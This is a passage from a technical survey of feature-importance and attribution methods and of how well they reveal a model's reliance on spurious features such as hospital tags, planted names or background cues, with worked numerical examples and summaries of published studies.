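One such measure is conditional permutation, which replaces the feature with a value that is plausible given the rest of the input and records how much the model's loss rises. In our example, we would shuffle tags only among images with the same lesion shape. With many numerical features, few examples match closely enough for this. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) analyses a common workaround, which predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the examples and adds them back to the predictions.

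The workaround is valid if the errors have the same distribution whatever the other features are. It would not work for the tag, which is coded as 0 or 1. The tag averages 0.9 for irregular lesions and 0.1 for regular ones, so a shuffled error of 0.1 could give a regular lesion a tag value of 0.2, which the tag can't take.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) retrains the model without the feature and compares its loss with the original model's. Suppose the original classifier gives the true probabilities, and the tag and the shape agree in 90% of images. Shuffling the tag freely raises the average logarithmic loss by 0.169 bits, and shuffling it among images with the same shape raises it by 0.070 bits. Retraining without the tag raises it by 0.038 bits, which is the mutual information between the tag and the disease once the shape is known.

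Conditional permutation gives a larger score than retraining because the original model still uses the randomly drawn values, which can make its predictions worse, while a retrained model learns to predict without the feature. With squared error and ideal models, the increase in error is exactly twice as large. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional permutation is also less sensitive to estimation errors. With enough data, it gives a useless feature a score near zero if either the prediction model or the method for drawing replacements is accurate. Retraining compares two separately fitted models, and a difference between their estimation errors can look like an effect of the feature.

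An average over a dataset can hide the patients for whom a feature matters, so *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) applies conditional replacement to single predictions. With squared differences, the score is the variance of the output over plausible replacements plus the squared distance between the actual output and the average output over those replacements. For a patient with an irregular lesion and a tag, replacing the tag gives a score of 0.0081 + 0.0009 = 0.009. For a patient with an irregular lesion and no tag, the score is 0.0081 + 0.0729 = 0.081, nine times as high, because that combination is unusual and its output of 0.6 is far from the average of 0.87.

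Like removal scores, all these measures can miss features that duplicate each other. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that conditional permutation and retraining give each of two identical features a score of zero, however large their weights in the model. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring closely related features, such as temperature and season, as a group.

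### The MCIR score

The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio, or MCIR, compares what a feature adds with what it and its closest correlates provide together. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, designed it to explain models whose features depend strongly on one another. For each feature i, the method first selects a small neighbourhood of features that are strongly related to it. The score is then:

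MCIR = 2U / (U + J)

U = I(output; feature i | neighbourhood)

J = I(output; feature i and neighbourhood)

I stands for mutual information, and the bar means "given". U is the information the feature shares with the model's output beyond what the neighbourhood provides. J is the information the feature and its neighbourhood together share with the output. U can't exceed J, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

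In the shape-only classifier, the tag adds nothing once the shape is known, so its MCIR is zero. The original classifier gives a different output for each of the four combinations of shape and tag, so its output identifies both features. When the shape and tag agree in 90% of images, the tag has 0.469 bits of uncertainty once the shape is known, so U is 0.469. J is 1.469 bits, because the shape adds another bit. The tag's MCIR is 0.938 / 1.938, or 0.48.

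The shape also scores 0.48, although switching the shape changes the output by 0.5 and switching the tag changes it by only 0.3. The formula depends on how much information the output carries about a feature, and in this example a tiny change in the output would carry as much information as a large one. The score is also relative to the neighbourhood, so a feature that shares very little information with the output gets the maximum score of 1 if its neighbours share none.

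Sengupta and colleagues report the clearest advantage over other methods when they added near-duplicates of existing features. The comparisons on real data were mixed. Two exact copies of a feature both score zero if each is in the other's neighbourhood. The researchers note that statistical dependence alone cannot show which copy is the original.

### Which method answers which question

Recent comparisons try to match each method to a question. Ewald and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether a feature is related to the label by itself, given all the other features, or given a chosen set of them. They recommend a model trained only on the feature for the first, and conditional permutation or retraining for the second. Du and colleagues also ask how a signal is spread over correlated features. The table applies these distinctions and those of Chen and colleagues to the shape-only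 classifier, assuming the classifier's outputs are the true probabilities.

| Question | Method | Score of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's output change if we set the tag? | Independent fill-in | 0 |
| What output should we expect if we know only that there is a tag? | Conditional fill-in | 0.320 bits |
| Does the tag predict the disease by itself? | A model trained only on the tag | 0.320 bits |
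| Does the tag add anything to the shape? | Conditional permutation or retraining | 0 |
| How much of the signal do the shape and the tag each carry? | Shapley shares with conditional fill-in | 0.16 of the probability |

The comparisons differ on what ordinary permutation importance detects. Ewald and colleagues link it to a feature's own relationship with the label, and only if the features satisfy strict independence conditions. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that it detects whether a feature adds information to the others. An ideal model ignores any feature that adds none, so shuffling that feature has no effect. The classifier that predicts disease when exactly one feature is present supports their argument, because the tag is useless alone but shuffling it ruins the predictions.

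However, their argument concerns ideal models. They treat a trained model as an estimate of the relationships in the data and assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. The linear model with weights of 0.36 and −0.36 shows how a real model can depart from this ideal when two features are almost identical. The warning from Ewald and colleagues is more useful to an auditor judging one particular model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also acknowledge that they know of no fully valid statistical test for permutation importance.

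Researchers also disagree about how features should share credit. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement, that a feature score zero exactly when it adds no information to the others. Shapley shares with conditional fill-in fail this test. In their simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6, but both received credit. For someone choosing which genes to study, crediting the second feature would be a false discovery.

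Du and colleagues accept this requirement for selecting features but not for explaining how a signal reaches a model. Their method converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features. If two features are identical, it credits each with the entire signal, even if only one has any weight in the model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this can inflate the importance of irrelevant features. Du and colleagues also caution that a high score does not mean a feature is indispensable.

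## Whether the scores reveal reliance on a spurious feature

An auditor may not need to know exactly how much credit a hospital tag deserves, as long as the score shows that the model relies on it. Researchers disagree about whether the scores can show even that, and the answer depends on what the auditor already knows. An auditor who suspects the tag wants to check whether the model uses it, while one with a list of fifty possible features wants to know which to test first. The task is hardest for an auditor who has never noticed the tags and has to discover them from the scores.

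### The impossibility theorem

The main theoretical objection concerns attribution methods, which give each feature a share of a prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many of these methods can fail completely at the simple task of predicting how the output responds when a feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear.

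Completeness, the efficiency axiom of Shapley shares, requires the shares to add up to the prediction minus the model's average output over a baseline. The baseline can be a dataset or a single reference input. Under linearity, if a model is a sum of separate functions of the individual features, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a reference input b, such as a black image, to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

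share of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average rate at which the output changes with feature i

If a model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes that feature's share at f(x) − f(b), whatever the function does between b and x. Suppose the only input is the brightness of a hospital tag, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a white one. The patient's tag has a brightness of 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Here are four possible models.

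| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.45 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.55 | Share of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The tag's share is 0.5 in models A, B and C, but making the tag slightly brighter has no effect in A, raises the output sharply in B and lowers it in C. Model D behaves identically to A for tag values near the patient's, but the tag's share in D is 0.

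The proof extends this to any number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen share by adjusting the model's output far from the input. So someone who knows only the share can't tell whether the model responds to a small change in the feature.

They judge a test by two numbers. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting a response, among all the models that respond. Its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly reporting no response, among all the models that don't. For any test that uses only the share:

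sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing. The gradient at the input doesn't have this problem if the changes are small enough, because it is the rate of change at that point. The gradient is 0, 5, −1.5 and 0 for the four models.

Given this result, a Shapley value near zero doesn't by itself show that a feature has no effect, although it is often read that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

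### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a test could still work well for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for one simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution. For these models, the sign of the share gives the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time but less than half, which is poor but better than guessing.

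Auditors also tend to care more about the effect of removing the tag than of making it slightly brighter. For all four one-feature models, the share equals the drop in output when the tag is removed, so it measures that effect correctly.

When a model uses several features, a Shapley value can also fail to reveal reliance on a spurious one. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.7 for an irregular lesion with a tag and 0.6 without one, but 0.2 for a regular lesion with a tag and 0.5 without one, and all four combinations are equally common. For a patient with an irregular lesion and a tag, revealing the tag first lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.45, and revealing it second raises the output from 0.65 to 0.7. The tag's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, even though painting the tag out of the image would lower the prediction by 0.1.

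The theorem does not cover Shapley shares with conditional fill-in when features are correlated. Being outside the theorem is hardly an advantage for someone looking for reliance, because this method gave the unused tag a share of 0.16 in the shape-only classifier, where a linear method would have to give it zero. The theorem also covers only conclusions drawn from a single input's attribution, whereas an auditor can compare many inputs, with and without tags.

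To find out how ordinary networks behave, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalones, and three were sets of small images. They took 20 test examples from each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output. They then checked whether the feature's share predicted both which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

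SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient and LIME, did much better on some tabular datasets but not on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods than the tabular results, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, while a hospital tag covers many pixels and is either present or absent.

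The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ of the input. We try n random values and report a response if any of them changes the output enough. If the model doesn't respond to the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is:

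sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. If several features may matter only together, the number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per try falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% then takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

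This limitation comes from assuming almost nothing about the model or about which values matter. Someone who suspects that the model relies on a watermark can paint it out and compare the model's outputs for the original and edited images.

### Confirming a suspected feature

Editing isn't always possible, so an attribution map that could confirm a suspicion would be useful. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting signals in the training images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. In the bone-age task, for instance, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty.

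To establish which models relied on the signal, the researchers took images that a model had assigned to other classes, added the signal and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. A model counted as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. The study used this intervention test to judge the explanations.

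The researchers then compared attribution maps using a similarity index on which values above 0.75 indicate high similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 weak. An ideal map for a model that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. They tested four methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; Integrated Gradients; and Guided Backpropagation, which uses a modified gradient. The table gives the results for the tag in the bone-age task.

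| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both reliant and normal models, though somewhat less for normal ones. In the dog-breed task, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, which has no clear outline for a map to highlight.

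Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how the output changes when the network's internal activity shifts towards a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it had trouble detecting the blur. TCAV also can't test for a concept the user hasn't thought of.

Reading reliance directly from an attribution is also risky with inputs other than images. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to two networks that detect malware from a program's raw bytes. They measured the share of total attribution that fell on each part of the file, across 210 malicious and 210 harmless Windows programs. The compiled code received about half. In harmless programs, the unused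 space that a compiler leaves between sections received 26% in one network and 41% in the other, and Perasso and colleagues conclude that the networks rely partly on spurious features.

The conclusion may be right. A non-zero share means the network responds to those bytes somewhere between an empty file and the real program. But the points in between aren't programs, and the share doesn't show how much the verdict on a real program depends on the unused space. Overwriting those bytes would test that dependence directly.

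A share of zero can also be misleading when the model never received the feature. Data added after the last section of a file received no attribution from either network, but one network reads only the first megabyte of a file and the other reads even less. Most of the files were longer than a megabyte, so neither network received the end of them.

### Ranking a list of candidates

A score may help an auditor decide which features to test first, even if it can't establish whether the model relies on them. The screening step in *UNMASK* helps with this choice before the method edits any texts, and the Token Spuriosity Index can help an auditor choose which images to inspect more closely.

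For text, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) tested whether scores rank a planted shortcut above a harmless word. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify 24,862 film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one of two planted names, one used only in positive reviews and the other only in negative reviews.

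Even this small number had a large effect. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews when they contained the "negative" actor's name, and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative reviews when they contained the "positive" actor's name. When planted names made up 1% of the data, the model relied on them almost completely.

Eshuijs and colleagues then inserted either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and compared their scores. LIME separated the two names well, and Integrated Gradients did worse. The researchers also introduced Head-based Token Attribution, which finds attention heads (the components that move information between words) whose output already favours one label, and traces that output back to individual words.

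This method ranked the names about as well as LIME but left a wider gap between the scores of the planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing which names are planted. The method also needs only one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

The researchers confirmed the finding by switching off the attention heads that the method had identified. Misleading names then reduced accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30, while accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. This is good evidence that these heads carried much of the shortcut's effect.

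The test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew where the planted name was and compared it only with other names in the same position. An auditor would have to pick the name out from all the other words in the review, many of which legitimately affect the prediction. The new method can also assign importance to a full stop if the model has gathered information about the whole sentence there. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only actors' names, and they say other kinds of shortcuts need further study.

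### Discovering a feature that nobody suspects

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only untagged images. On these images, the maps from tag-reliant and normal models in the bone-age task had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal the auditor doesn't know about.

The numbers alone don't establish this, because a similarity below 0.4 means the maps differed considerably. But an auditor usually has only one model, with no normal version for comparison. Two normal models would also produce somewhat different maps, so even a visible difference might not be caused by the tag.

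Adebayo and colleagues therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned beforehand that the model might use spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. "Influential images" are the training images that most affected a prediction.

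| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rated the reliant model below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. But unwarned participants who used SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the reliant model a point lower than the normal one, while those without an explanation rated the two equally. These explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model, and a lower rating doesn't mean they had found the signal.

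#### Information that people can't see

Explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut that people don't notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human participants with a classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 models that relied on the signal and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 models of each, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

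The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that the explanations helped it do no better than guessing. Cardozo and colleagues derive the idea from information theory. A perfect classifier's average loss would give the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, which here is the number of bits that one explanation provides about whether the model relies on the spurious feature. They report accuracy instead because real classifiers are usually too far from perfect for their loss to give a good estimate of the divergence.

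The most surprising results come from images that had no planted signal and belonged to classes unconnected with that signal. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on these images for two datasets of simple shapes. Integrated Gradients produced the heat maps, and "concepts" are image properties that a separate method extracted from the network.

| Signal | Heat maps, dSprites (%) | Influential images, dSprites (%) | Concepts, dSprites (%) | Heat maps, 3dshapes (%) | Influential images, 3dshapes (%) | Concepts, 3dshapes (%) |
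|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 59.0 | 86.0 | 57.8 | 100 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| Stripe | 68.9 | 82.9 | 59.6 | 99.7 | 84.4 | 63.6 |
| Noise | 61.0 | 70.7 | 65.2 | 98.4 | 64.5 | 56.6 |

On 3dshapes, the heat maps almost perfectly identified the models that relied on the spurious signal, although people could find no obvious sign of that signal in the maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious features in a form that people can't perceive.

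They also found a weakness in the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In an artificial test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, close to the 1.0 of an ideal method. The trained classifier, however, was right only 51% of the time with the noise. Similarity values are therefore hard to interpret without comparing them to the values for random maps.

The reply is convincing that the scores contain information about a model's reliance on a spurious feature, but less convincing that they would help an auditor discover an unknown one. The classifier was trained on 70 models that relied on the same signal it was meant to detect, and an auditor who could produce such models would already know about the signal. The two kinds of models were also trained on different images, and the classifier may have detected side effects of this that would not be the same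 for another shortcut. The results don't show that a classifier trained on models that rely on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes.

#### Flagging unusual predictions

Unlike this classifier, the method in *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs no examples labelled as reliant. It applies to models that classify an image together with a text, and looks for predictions that depend on the two in unusual proportions. In one example, a model diagnosed a collapsed lung from a tube in the image, although the accompanying report ruled the condition out. The image received 87% of the attribution, an unusual share for this model. Editing the tube out changed the diagnosis.

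The method first generates edited versions of the image and text that change the prediction. It then calculates the log odds of the original prediction for all four combinations of original and edited inputs. Suppose these are 3 for both originals, 2.5 for the original image with the edited text, −0.5 for the edited image with the original text, and −1 for both edited versions. The contributions are:

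image: 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5

text: −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5

interaction: 3 − 2.5 − (−0.5) + (−1) = 0

The three scores add up to 4, the total change in the log odds. The method compares them with the scores of a reference population and flags the prediction if its nearest neighbours in that population are unusually far away.

Hasić and colleagues planted three shortcuts: a mark in the corner of digit images, a line naming a site in the accompanying text, and a hospital marker in chest X-rays. They kept only cases in which the model followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence. With the threshold set at the most unusual tenth of the reference population, the method flagged every image shortcut, 73.8% of the text shortcuts, and no inputs without a shortcut. Loosening the threshold to a fifth raised detection of the text shortcuts to 81.0% but produced false alarms for 4.4% of the digits and 6.7% of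 the X-rays.

These figures come from small groups, with at most 15 inputs each for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. A method that detected only three-quarters of shortcuts would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates image, text and interaction, distinguished shortcut cases from others almost as well. The new method's clearer advantage is that its edits show where the shortcut is. The edited area overlapped closely with the planted marks in both datasets.

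The shortcuts were also easier to find because they were rare. The corner mark and the site line each appeared in 2% of the inputs, and the hospital marker in 6%. If a model relied on a tag in nearly every image, that reliance would be normal for the model and would not stand out. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may remain undetected and that unusual predictions can be legitimate. The method is therefore better suited to finding occasional failures than to finding a shortcut that affects the whole model.

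#### An agent that proposes and tests features

An AI agent can also search for shortcuts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can process images. The agent finds or generates images that a vision model scores highly, forms a hypothesis about what they have in common, edits images to test it and writes a conclusion.

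The agent then checks the conclusion on newly generated images, some with the suspected feature and some without. If the vision model's scores don't differ as expected, it revises its hypothesis and starts again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs took two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted reliance in 18 categories, such as colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the image. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if a particular feature was missing. One bird detector, for example, gave full scores only to birds on beaches. The agent's conclusions predicted the models' scores better after each round of checking. When reliance was strong, another language model chose the agent's descriptions over those of three simpler methods in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no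 difference.

Another ten models relied on two features. When both had to be present, as in a detector for wooden benches on beaches, the agent identified both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it identified both in only 20%, apparently because it stopped after finding one. Each percentage comes from only five models, but removal scores have a similar weakness when either of two features is enough.

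The agent also examined widely used models, in which nobody had planted a reliance on a particular feature. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The models' scores on newly generated images supported these findings, although images generated with and without a crosswalk may also differ in other ways.

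Of the approaches discussed here, this one comes closest to discovering an unsuspected feature, because it needs neither a list of candidates nor a normal model for comparison. Its success depends on which hypotheses the agent generates. Its conclusions were less accurate when the reliance was unexpected, as with an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations may be the reason. Newer language models may do better. The planted features were also easy to name and generate, unlike the faint differences between X-ray machines.

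### When a large contribution counts as evidence of a spurious feature

All these methods look for reliance, but a person has to judge whether the feature is spurious. *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) tries to automate this judgement too. Its method assumes that features contributing a lot to a model's confidence are likely to be spurious, and removes them.

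They measure confidence by energy, which they calculate from the class scores fₖ before the network converts them to probabilities:

E = −log Σ exp(fₖ)

The larger the class scores, the lower the energy. The features are the channels of the network, the numbers it passes to its final layer. For class k, the evidence energy of channel i is approximately:

eᵢ = −pₖ × wᵢ × aᵢ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of the class, wᵢ is the weight from the channel to that class, and aᵢ is the channel's value. If the probability is 0.9, a channel with a weight of 2 and a value of 1.5 has an evidence energy of −2.7, while one with a weight and value of 1 has −0.9. The method averages the evidence energy over the training examples of each class, deletes the connections from the channels with the lowest averages, and retrains the final layer.

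Energy can change while confidence measures based on probabilities stay the same. For example, adding 5 to every class score lowers the energy by 5 but leaves every probability, and therefore the divergence from uniform, unchanged.

He and colleagues justify the assumption with the hypothesis, also important to the work of Shah and colleagues, that networks prefer simple features and that spurious features are often simple. They also prove that if the spurious part of the data is less noisy than the core part, then for any two channels in a simplified linear network, the one whose contribution depends more on the spurious part is more likely to have the lower evidence energy. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the core feature is less noisy. Even where it applies, using evidence energy to pick the channel that depends more on the spurious part can still produce many mistakes.

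Erasing channels by evidence energy worked well on photographs of land birds and water birds. A model trained the ordinary way was right only 63.7% of the time for the worst combination of bird and background. Erasing channels raised this to 81.3% without extra unbiased data to retrain the final layer. In another experiment on the birds, with a larger network, the method did almost as well when tuned on biased data (85.8%) as when tuned on unbiased data (86.6%).

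He and colleagues also compared evidence energy with a more direct measure, the difference between a channel's values in training data and in less biased data. For one class in a dataset of human actions, the correlation was 0.70. This supports the method for that class, but some channels may contribute strongly and still be equally reliable in both kinds of data.

A large contribution is still generally weak evidence that a feature is spurious, because a good model should also get most of its confidence from some of its features. In the invented classifier, the irregular shape raises the probability of disease by 0.25, and the tag raises it by 0.15. A rule that removed the largest contributor would remove the shape and keep the tag. If developers fixed the classifier so that it ignored the tag, the shape would stand out even more.

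A high detection rate would not solve this if most channels were core. Suppose 20 of 100 channels are spurious, and the method flags 60% of them but only 20% of the 80 core channels. Deleting the flagged channels would remove 12 spurious channels and 16 core ones. Experiments by He and colleagues showed a similar limit. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background first rose as they erased more channels by evidence energy, then dropped steeply once they had erased more than half, probably because they were removing core features.

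An experiment with coloured digits shows why a feature's contribution can't establish whether the feature is spurious. Every 0 in the training data was red and every 1 was green. The method could produce a model that classified by colour with 98.7% accuracy or one that classified by digit with 97.3%, depending on the labels of the validation data. The training data were equally consistent with both tasks, so no score based only on those data and the model could be used to identify the spurious feature.

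A high score for one feature is better evidence that the model relies on a spurious feature when no single feature should contribute much in that task, as Gardner and colleagues assume for words in language understanding. That assumption doesn't hold for medical images, where one clearly visible fracture may be enough for a diagnosis.

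## Which correlations are spurious, and when relying on them does harm

In language tasks, Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. By that standard, a high stand-alone score for any word is a fault. Others accept that single words can mislead a model but disagree that every such correlation is spurious.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. The rule gives both words the same status, yet reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

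### Uninformative words and irrelevant words

A word is uninformative if knowing only that word leaves every label equally likely. It is irrelevant if changing it, with the rest of the text fixed, never changes the correct label. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other. Each review has a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, and its sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

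Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The label distribution for reviews containing "pizza" then diverges from uniform by 0.278 bits, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the correct label. A model that learned this correlation would do badly wherever people prefer sushi.

Now let a be the share of positive reviews without a negation ("is delicious" as opposed to "isn't disappointing"), and b the share of negative reviews without one ("is disappointing" as opposed to "isn't delicious"). If positive and negative reviews are equally common:

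the verb is uninformative only if a = b

the adjective is uninformative only if a = 1 − b

Both conditions hold only when a and b are 0.5, so half of all reviews would have to contain a negation. If nine in ten reviews of each kind contain none, 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive, and the word scores 0.531 bits even though nobody introduced a bias into the data. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so Eisenstein expects datasets that satisfy them all to be vanishingly rare.

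When a and b are both 0.5, the verb and the adjective each score zero, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. The same is true of the two features in the classifier that predicts disease when exactly one of them is present: each scores zero, but changing either one reverses the prediction.

Eisenstein concludes that a word must be informative to be spurious in the causal sense, but that not every informative word is spurious. Identifying the spurious ones requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the actors' names have no bearing on whether a film review is positive. Correlations with irrelevant words also tend to be more fragile, because how often people mention or praise pizza varies more between datasets than the meaning of "amazing" does.

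### Words that the right answer depends on

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate irrelevant features from necessary ones with two probabilities borrowed from the study of causation:

probability of necessity = the chance that the correct label would change if we replaced the feature, among examples that have both the feature and the label

probability of sufficiency = the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither

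One definition of a feature's spuriousness is 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, whereas the word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. If a premise describes a sum that grows over time, the hypothesis that it "will not grow" is a contradiction, and nobody could know that without reading "not". But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction.

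By this definition almost every word is somewhat spurious, since context can override nearly anything, and Joshi and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict. The probability of necessity is more useful for interpreting a score. The model has made a mistake if editing an irrelevant feature changes its prediction, but the prediction should change if editing a necessary feature changes the correct label. *UNMASK* avoids this ambiguity by rewriting the text so that the correct label stays the same, which is why the failed rewrites of "never" mattered.

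To test whether a model treats a necessary feature as sufficient, researchers usually collect examples that share the feature but have different labels. Those examples also introduce other features, which can determine the result. Joshi and colleagues tested models on sentence pairs in which most or all of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. Some pairs came from HANS, a set written to expose reliance on word overlap, and the rest came from MNLI, the models' fine-tuning dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent.

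| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, not entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa seems to rely heavily on word overlap in HANS and hardly at all in MNLI. The HANS pairs also require understanding passive sentences and words such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may have caused some of RoBERTa's errors.

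Uneven accuracy across groups can be just as misleading. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, balancing the labels so that overlap didn't predict them. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. These can require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, which pairs with nearly identical wording rarely require. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature they had added, two exclamation marks, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

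Joshi and colleagues also deleted each feature from the model's internal representation. Removing overlap sharply lowered accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments, while removing the exclamation marks had little effect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma had shown that such deletions can destroy other information when the feature and the label are correlated. Joshi and colleagues balanced their data first, so this objection is weaker here but still applies.

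### What balancing the data would remove

If informative words are a fault in the data, the obvious remedy is to add or remove examples until no word is informative. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this removes either too little or too much. Their smallest example has four training texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
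| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

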